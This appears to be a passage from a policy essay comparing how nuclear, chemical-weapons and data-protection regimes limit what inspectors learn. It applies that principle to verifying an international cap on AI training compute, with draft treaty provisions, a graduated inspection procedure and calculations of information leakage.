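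It is uncertain how well managed access would work in a serious dispute between governments. No state requested a challenge inspection, the most intrusive kind, in the Chemical Weapons Convention's first 25 years, so experience with them comes from exercises.

### A green light or a red one

Covering equipment doesn't help when inspectors have to check the secret object itself. A disarmament treaty might require proof that a sealed container holds a nuclear warhead, but the radiation that identifies a warhead can also reveal how it works. An information barrier is a device that measures the radiation, compares it with agreed criteria inside closed electronics, and shows only a green or red light.

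In 2007, British and Norwegian researchers began to develop an information barrier, a device that checks an object without displaying the measurements. Its detector measures gamma rays, which different forms of plutonium emit at different energies. The electronics can therefore check whether plutonium is present and whether its composition is typical of weapons. In a 2009 exercise, Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, played the nuclear power, and Britain played the state without them. A radioactive substitute replaced the plutonium.

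The host worries that the device secretly stores the measurements, while the inspectors worry that it shows green whatever is in the container. The inspectors would like to take it apart after use, but by then it has measured a real warhead, and the host can't be sure that no trace remains inside. One answer is to build several identical copies, use one at random and let the inspectors dismantle others. If the host tampered with one copy out of ten, the inspectors would have only a 10% chance of using that one.

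Choosing copies at random does not help if they all have the same flaw, perhaps in a commercial chip too complicated for either side to examine completely. In 2019, Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser described a barrier built around a 1970s processor that has only a few thousand transistors and whose designers could not have expected it to be used to measure warheads. Using such a processor makes hidden functions less likely but doesn't exclude them, and no treaty has yet relied on such a device. A green light also shows only that an item met the criteria agreed in advance. If those criteria concern only the plutonium, a suitable lump of plutonium that was never part of a warhead could pass.

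### What European courts call necessary

Data-protection law applies a similar principle to information about people. Under Article 5 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, an organization may collect personal data only for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes. The data must be "limited to what is necessary" for those purposes, and the organization may generally keep them in identifiable form only as long as the purposes require. It must also be able to show that it complies. Violations can bring fines of up to 20 million euros or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

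A dispute over train tickets shows how strictly a court can read the word "necessary". The French railway's online shop required customers to choose between "Monsieur" and "Madame". The association Mousse complained to the French regulator, which rejected the complaint, and the case reached the EU's Court of Justice. In January 2025 the court found that the railway did not need a title to sell a ticket, since it could address customers in neutral terms. The railway also pointed to night trains with compartments reserved for one sex, but the court found that this could not justify asking every customer, including those who traveled by day.

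The GDPR protects identifiable living people. In a data center, that includes customers whose names appear in prompts and patients whose records are in the training data. It doesn't protect a company's training methods or a state's list of its chips. Companies have to rely on trade-secret law and contracts for their methods, and national security is outside the regulation's scope. An inspection could therefore comply with the GDPR and still expose most of what operators and governments want to hide.

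### Who decides, who can widen the rule, and what happens to the surplus

All these regimes limit information to what is necessary, but they differ in who applies the limit and how it can change.

| Regime | Who decides what is necessary | Who can widen it | What happens to surplus information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | The IAEA and each state, in detailed arrangements; arbitrators settle most disputes | Both parties together; under the protocol, the Board can extend the equipment lists | The IAEA keeps it secret, with no fixed date for deletion |
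| Chemical weapons | The OPCW within the treaty's rules; the host says what it considers sensitive | Member states, by amending the treaty | Inspectors must not record it |
| Warhead barrier | Both sides, when they agree on the device's criteria | Both sides, by agreeing on a new device | It should never leave the device |
| GDPR | The organization that collects the data, then regulators and courts | Legislators; an organization can also state a new lawful purpose | The organization must delete it or make it anonymous |

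The nuclear and chemical regimes take nearly opposite approaches to changing their rules. Under the Additional Protocol, the IAEA's Board can add items to the equipment lists on the advice of an expert group, and the additions take effect after four months without a new signature from each state. The chemical convention has a simplified procedure for technical changes, but Article XV bars its use for the main confidentiality rules and the rules on challenge inspections. Changing those takes a formal amendment, which a single negative vote can block. This protects inspected states from a gradual loss of secrecy, but if inspectors discovered a gap like the one in Iraq, the state that benefited from it could block an amendment to close it.

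The Board's power covers only the lists of activities and equipment. A new kind of access or declaration would again require each state's agreement. States thus allowed in advance for changes in technology but kept control over how far inspectors could go.

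## Writing data minimization into an AI agreement

An agreement on a compute cap could divide powers in the same way, so that experts can change technical numbers quickly while only governments can give inspectors new kinds of access. The drafters would also have to turn the word "minimum" into rules that inspectors can apply on site. Under a cap on training runs, inspectors need to know whether the largest declared run and all unaccounted operations together stay below 10^25. The following provisions, written for the example treaty, would release little else:

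1. Every 30 days, the operator reports the facts listed in Annex A. Inspectors can require other facts only by following the steps in Annex B.
2. For quantities, the operator reports only whether they are above or below a limit, or which of several agreed bands they fall into.
3. Alarms go out at once. Routine figures follow 60 days later, as totals for all of the operator's sites.
4. Machines analyze measurements and content on the site, and only results in an agreed format leave it.
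5. The host may examine any inspection device, and it receives a copy of everything the devices send out.
6. After a report without discrepancies, inspectors delete their measurements within 30 days. They keep running totals and hashes.
7. Inspectors and their governments may use the information only to judge compliance with the cap.
8. A joint technical body may change limits and bands. A new fact enters Annex A only with the consent of the inspected states.

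Annex A could list only three facts: which chips are on the site, whether the meters and seals are intact, and whether the total compute is below the cap. This closed list limits what inspectors can demand, but it shouldn't stop them from reporting a truck they happen to see unloading unregistered chips, or from listening to an employee. Otherwise an operator could choose a way of cheating that the list doesn't cover.

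### Testing the provisions

Reporting in bands protects less than it seems to, because a series of reports can reveal how fast a run is growing. Suppose the operator reports the size of its largest run in bands of 2 × 10^24 operations, and the run grows by 9 × 10^23 a month. A single report reveals almost nothing about the growth rate. But the run enters a new band in its third, fifth, seventh and ninth months, and a rival who assumes steady progress can work out from those dates that the run grows by between 8.9 × 10^23 and 10^24 operations a month.

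Bands can also make honest operators fail, because inspectors have to assume the top of each band. A run of 6.1 × 10^24 operations with another 2.1 × 10^24 unaccounted for is well below the cap, but inspectors would count it as 8 × 10^24 plus 4 × 10^24, which exceeds the cap. Having a machine add the exact figures and report only "above" or "below" avoids both problems, but both sides must then trust the machine. Bands are probably good enough for a domestic regulator, which can punish false figures.

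Delay is more dangerous because the example facility, at full speed, could reach the cap in less than 28 hours, so even a monthly report may come too late. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that inspectors get no warning if they discover a run only after the operator has trained and copied the model. The parties can delay figures that reveal an operator's habits, but not alarms.

Pooling figures across sites hides which site is busy, and it fits the cap because a run can spread over several sites. If ten sites each have 5 × 10^23 operations unaccounted for, a developer whose largest run took 4 × 10^24 can show that the run and the unaccounted operations total at most 9 × 10^24, without giving a figure for any single site. Inspectors would see the site-by-site breakdown only if the pooled total were too high.

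One argument for having a program analyze records on site is that both sides can read all of its code, while nobody can check what a human inspector remembers. Harack (2026) reports in *AI Verification* that the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated how organizations can inspect code together and then run it on data that each keeps private. Harack considers this ready for regulators and commercial models, but wouldn't rely on present hardware to protect state secrets from the United States or China. Inspectors also need some secrecy, because an operator that knows the test in advance can prepare work that passes it. The parties can publish the program but let inspectors randomly choose which records it examines at the last moment.

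The host's right to examine equipment gives it limited protection. If inspectors install 1,000 power meters and tamper with 50, a host that takes 50 meters apart has about a 93% chance of finding at least one that was tampered with. If the inspectors tamper with only ten, the chance falls to about 40%, and a spy might need only one. The copy of outgoing messages protects the host better, because a meter that records too much does little harm if it can't send the recording and never leaves the site.

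Early deletion dates conflict with long training runs. Baker and colleagues suggest that operators keep sensitive data for perhaps a few days if nothing looks wrong, and store it in the owner's country. But an operator that erased January's records in February couldn't answer a question about January in April. One solution is for the operator to submit hashes of its records, and for inspectors to choose a small random sample from the hashes without seeing the data. The operator would then keep only the chosen records, and a few thousand a month could be enough. Inspectors should choose only after the hashes are submitted, because Baker and colleagues warn that an operator that learns of the choice while the work is still going on could adjust its answers.

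Large customers could keep their own logs and submit them on request. Baker and colleagues also consider letting customers with little data simply vouch for it. But these customers might not notice if a somewhat smaller model than the declared one answered them, and the operator could use the saved computation for something else.

The ban on other uses is the weakest provision because nobody can verify it. An analyst who learns that a rival's newest cluster often breaks down can't forget this when advising on a military budget. The other provisions therefore have to work even if governments ignore the ban.

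### MIRI's draft, European law and the September pledges

Scher and colleagues present their draft agreement as an example and leave its details for negotiators to settle. The draft's confidentiality rules conflict. Article X requires inspectors to take "absolute care" with sensitive information and pass on only what is pertinent to the agreement. But it also requires the technical body that coordinates the inspections to give the United States and China all the information it receives or generates, unfiltered.

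Besides the training code and data for runs above 10^22 operations, that body can ask for any other documents about a run, copies of the partly trained model, and later a copy of the finished one. Under a literal reading of Article X, those copies would go to a rival government. But Article XIII gives parties access to models they didn't train only if the owner agrees. Negotiators would have to decide which article prevails.

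Scher and colleagues propose sharing so much because they expect both powers to insist on reaching their own conclusions, with help from their own intelligence agencies. A filter could satisfy both powers only if both had helped to build it and received the same output.

The draft also leaves the list of inspection methods open. If the technical body decides that the current methods don't give enough assurance, the operator must switch off its chips, so it has a strong incentive to accept more intrusive methods. The draft comes closest to data minimization in its rules for sensitive sites, where inspectors may rely more on automated methods and have less physical access. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that other parties may consider this unfair.

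A suspected violation can lead to a challenge inspection within 24 hours, with up to 20 such inspections a year in each party's territory. The inspected party and the requesting party must both approve the inspectors. Each inspection requires consensus in an Executive Council whose first members would be the United States and China, so either country could veto an inspection of its own data centers.

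In an emergency, the draft lets the head of the technical body change the cap, the size of clusters covered, and the boundaries of forbidden research for 30 days without approval. This power doesn't cover inspection methods, but the Council can amend any part of the agreement by consensus. Other parties can only make recommendations, so they would have no vote on what inspectors may learn about their data centers.

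Under Article 78 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, authorities may request only data that are strictly necessary for assessing risks and exercising their powers, and they must delete the data once they no longer need them. The article explicitly protects trade secrets and source code. It has no closed list of facts that authorities may request and no fixed date for deletion, so a company that objects to a request has to argue about what "strictly necessary" means. That may be acceptable where a court can settle the dispute, but rival states have no court that both would obey.

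AP's *The problem with slowing down AI* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic committed to giving independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops, to monitor its safety practices. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that month that his company would do the same. Such broad access makes sense for evaluators who can't know in advance what they are looking for, but inspectors who only have to verify a count of computing operations need far less.

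Evaluators inside a company might notice things that no list covers, such as a project at an undeclared site, but they are there by the company's choice. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told AP that until the companies settle and publish their commitments, the arrangement is "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled". Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, objected that a few powerful companies in one country would be setting the rules for everyone. A domestic regulator could use such evaluators alongside a short list of required facts, but a foreign government would have little reason to trust evaluators it hadn't chosen.

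### A graduated procedure for the example facility

Annex B would set out what happens when the routine facts don't show compliance. Baker and colleagues describe increasingly intrusive responses to ambiguous evidence, which the parties could adapt. The procedure would stop as soon as the sum is shown to be below the cap.

| Step | Trigger | New fact released | Who or what examines the evidence |
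|---|---|---|---|
| Routine report | End of each 30-day period | Whether the sum is below 10^25 | Sealed device on site |
| Clarification | The device can't confirm that the sum is below 10^25 | Number of unexplained chip-hours, and the operator's explanation | Joint commission of experts |
| Closer measurement | The explanation has no independent support | Whether the chips were training during those hours | Sealed device, using stored power readings |
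| Machine check of content | The chips were training, or the readings are unclear | Whether the model's total, including those hours, is below 10^25 | Trusted cluster |
| Human review | The machine check fails twice | The part of the record that caused the failure | The operator's own staff first, then inspectors |

Suppose 94,000 of the example facility's chips serve customers in small groups with slow connections, so they can't join a large training run. The other 6,000 are in a training hall with fast connections and provide 4.32 million chip-hours in 30 days. The parties agreed to count declared training at 60% utilization and unexplained hours at full speed. The operator declares 3.6 million chip-hours of training on one new model and says the chips were idle for the remaining hours. The device counts the training as 7.8 × 10^24 operations, which is below the cap.

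But the meters show that the chips drew working levels of power during 700,000 of the chip-hours the operator declared idle. At full speed, they could have performed another 2.5 × 10^24 operations in that time, bringing the total to 1.03 × 10^25. The device therefore can't confirm compliance, and the procedure moves to clarification. One such result is a better trigger for clarification than a single sensor alarm, since an innocent facility can produce dozens of those alarms a month.

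Scher and colleagues would give a party 36 hours to acknowledge a question and five days to answer it. Baker and colleagues point to arms control treaties that sent such questions to a standing commission of experts. The operator explains that it had to restart the run from saved copies after hardware failures, and that its staff left the repeated hours out of the declaration. The explanation may be true, but it reveals how reliable the cluster is. The commission should therefore keep the dates and details to itself and tell the governments only how many hours are in dispute.

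A device on site then examines stored power readings from those hours and detects the rhythm of gradient updates, which would fit both the operator's explanation and a secret run. Inspectors could temporarily take more samples, which would take both sides time and give the operator a reason to keep better records. But more power readings would not show how many operations were used to train the model.

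For the machine check, the operator puts its training record into a trusted cluster, which checks it against the chips' snapshots from the disputed hours and counts the operations. Suppose the chips actually ran at 42% utilization. Training the model then took 6.5 × 10^24 operations, including the repeated work, and the cluster reports that the total is below the cap. The inspectors don't learn the number of operations or the utilization.

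The procedure must not give a cheater time to break the cap. The declared training leaves room for 2.2 × 10^24 operations under the cap, and the hall could perform these in just over four days at full speed, within the five days allowed for an answer. Baker and colleagues list a precautionary pause as an emergency measure and warn of its cost. Here the parties could pause only the hall, which holds 6% of the facility's chips, while the rest keep serving customers.

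If the machine check fails, inspectors should repeat it on another cluster before anyone reads code. Baker and colleagues also suggest letting the tests release more information, although even a little could reveal a training method. If people do have to read the code, the first to read it would be the operator's own employees, who may already have access.

Some cases will remain unclear. Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties for these, so that an operator can't build up a large violation from many small, doubtful ones. The agreement could, for example, count the unexplained 2.5 × 10^24 operations toward the developer's next model, leaving 7.5 × 10^24 for that model.

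### Reports that reveal more in combination

Critics can object that harmless facts may not stay harmless. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that better monitoring technology doesn't always make arms control easier, because it can also improve spying. Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, applies this to compute. A series of reports could show how often a laboratory starts new experiments. Combined with satellite images and data on power use, hiring and publications, the reports could reveal when the next model is due. An operator also has to consider what future software might find in reports a rival has stored.

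Daley therefore proposes a requirement he calls filterability. An inspection system must separate the finding on compliance from all other information, both technically and institutionally. The inspected party must be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Before the system is used, experts should test what it leaks when inspectors query it repeatedly and combine the answers with other data. Daley concedes that nobody knows whether filterability is possible against a state. He mentions research that measured and reduced leaks in six limited tasks, but no rule can control what intelligence agencies infer from their own sources.

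A simple verdict does fairly well by this standard. If a facility passes with probability p, each report carries on average

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. With p = 0.99, that is about 0.08 bits, or roughly one bit for a whole year of monthly reports. Choosing one of five equally likely bands would carry 2.3 bits every time. The register of chips reveals more, and so does the clarification step. A rival that wanted to learn about hardware failures might raise doubts on purpose. Only the sealed device should therefore be able to start the procedure from routine reports, and inspectors who act on a tip should have to show their evidence to the joint commission first.

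### Demands for more access

Inspectors who find nothing may ask to see more, and Daley explains how such demands can escalate. Fear of spying leads a state to restrict access, which leaves doubts about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement use these doubts to demand stricter inspections, which increase the fear of spying. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were based on political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept, not on seismology. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests.

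The parties can slow this process by defining success before inspections begin. They might require a 90% chance of detecting a run of 2 × 10^25 operations within 60 days. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival is cheating. If inspections that would catch cheating 90% of the time find nothing, the government should lower its estimate to about 1.1%. With inspections that would catch it 99% of the time, the estimate should fall to about 0.1%. The additional access would lower the estimate by only one more percentage point, which may not justify exposing much more information.

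This calculation depends on the 90% figure being right, and opponents will dispute it. Daley wants independent teams to attack the inspection system under agreed assumptions, disclose who pays them, and report their margins of error. New demands for access would then need evidence from such tests. The Group of Scientific Experts set a precedent by testing methods for detecting nuclear explosions long before governments agreed on the 1996 test ban, but its work took two decades, far too long for AI. Daley claims that testing will make it harder to invent technical objections, but not that it will end the political argument.

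As another safeguard, an agreement can set an expiry date for each fact added to the list in Annex A. To add a fact, inspectors would have to name a violation that the existing list would miss. The fact would drop off the list after a year unless tests had shown that it helps detect that violation.

### A cap that loses its meaning

Better algorithms weaken a fixed cap and can make a fixed list of facts outdated. Progress sometimes comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of progress.

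The parties can lower the cap without requiring inspectors to learn more facts. If methods keep improving threefold a year, the cap would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10^24 operations within two years. To rule out a run of that size at the example facility, inspectors would have to account for all but 0.4% of a month's chip-hours at full speed, compared with all but 3.9% today, so they would need much better accuracy. *How to Catch a GPU* finds that monitoring at declared sites remains fairly effective as the threshold falls, because inspectors can watch each chip separately, although the cost rises. The search for hidden sites fails first, and asking declared facilities for more facts would do little to prevent that.

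Lowering the training cap would still not cover inference. Daley accepts that training computation is only a temporary measure and expects the parties to change what they monitor. To monitor inference, inspectors would need to learn new facts, and the parties would have to negotiate access again.

The MIRI draft would enforce its restrictions on research through interviews with researchers, checks on where they work, and American and Chinese auditors inside some organizations. Inspectors would then need information about people as well as chips, and the list of required facts would grow far beyond the original three about a data center.

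### Short lists, long lists and power

A short list of what must be reported can help a cheater, as Iraq showed when it used activities it didn't have to report. The best remedy may be to change what happens when an operator keeps something secret. Mittelsteadt's *AI Verification* (2021) proposed such a rule for weapons that humans must control. The owner could withhold parts of the weapon's software from inspectors, who would then assume those parts contained AI until the owner proved otherwise.

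Under a compute cap, inspectors could assume that chips in a closed room spend all their time on one forbidden run at full speed. A hundred such chips would use up 3.2 × 10^24 operations of the operator's allowance in a year, nearly a third of the cap. The operator could keep a small military project entirely secret, but not a large one. The same rule could apply to a state that vetoes adding a new fact to Annex A, so the state could protect its secrets but its chips would still count toward the cap. The rule would not help inspectors find unregistered chips, for which they still depend on intelligence and whistleblowers.

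A long list of facts for inspectors to learn creates dangers for everyone else. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse central control of AI chips, monitoring of training runs and tracking of researchers. They reply that superintelligence built without an agreement could concentrate far more power in even fewer hands, and they suggest narrow powers, shared control and transparency as safeguards. Their reply will persuade only readers who share their view of superintelligence, because anyone who considers that danger remote would be accepting surveillance now to prevent something unlikely.

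The danger grows if the equipment that collects facts can also enforce the rules. The MIRI draft allows for chips that the Executive Council can switch off remotely when it can't verify compliance. Because the Council decides by consensus, the United States and China could each block a shutdown of their own chips, but together they could shut down any other party's. Baker and colleagues recommend that several parties approve any such action. For a plain cap, the parties could leave the switch out of the inspection equipment, since a meter can show whether an operator stayed below 10^25 FLOP without one.
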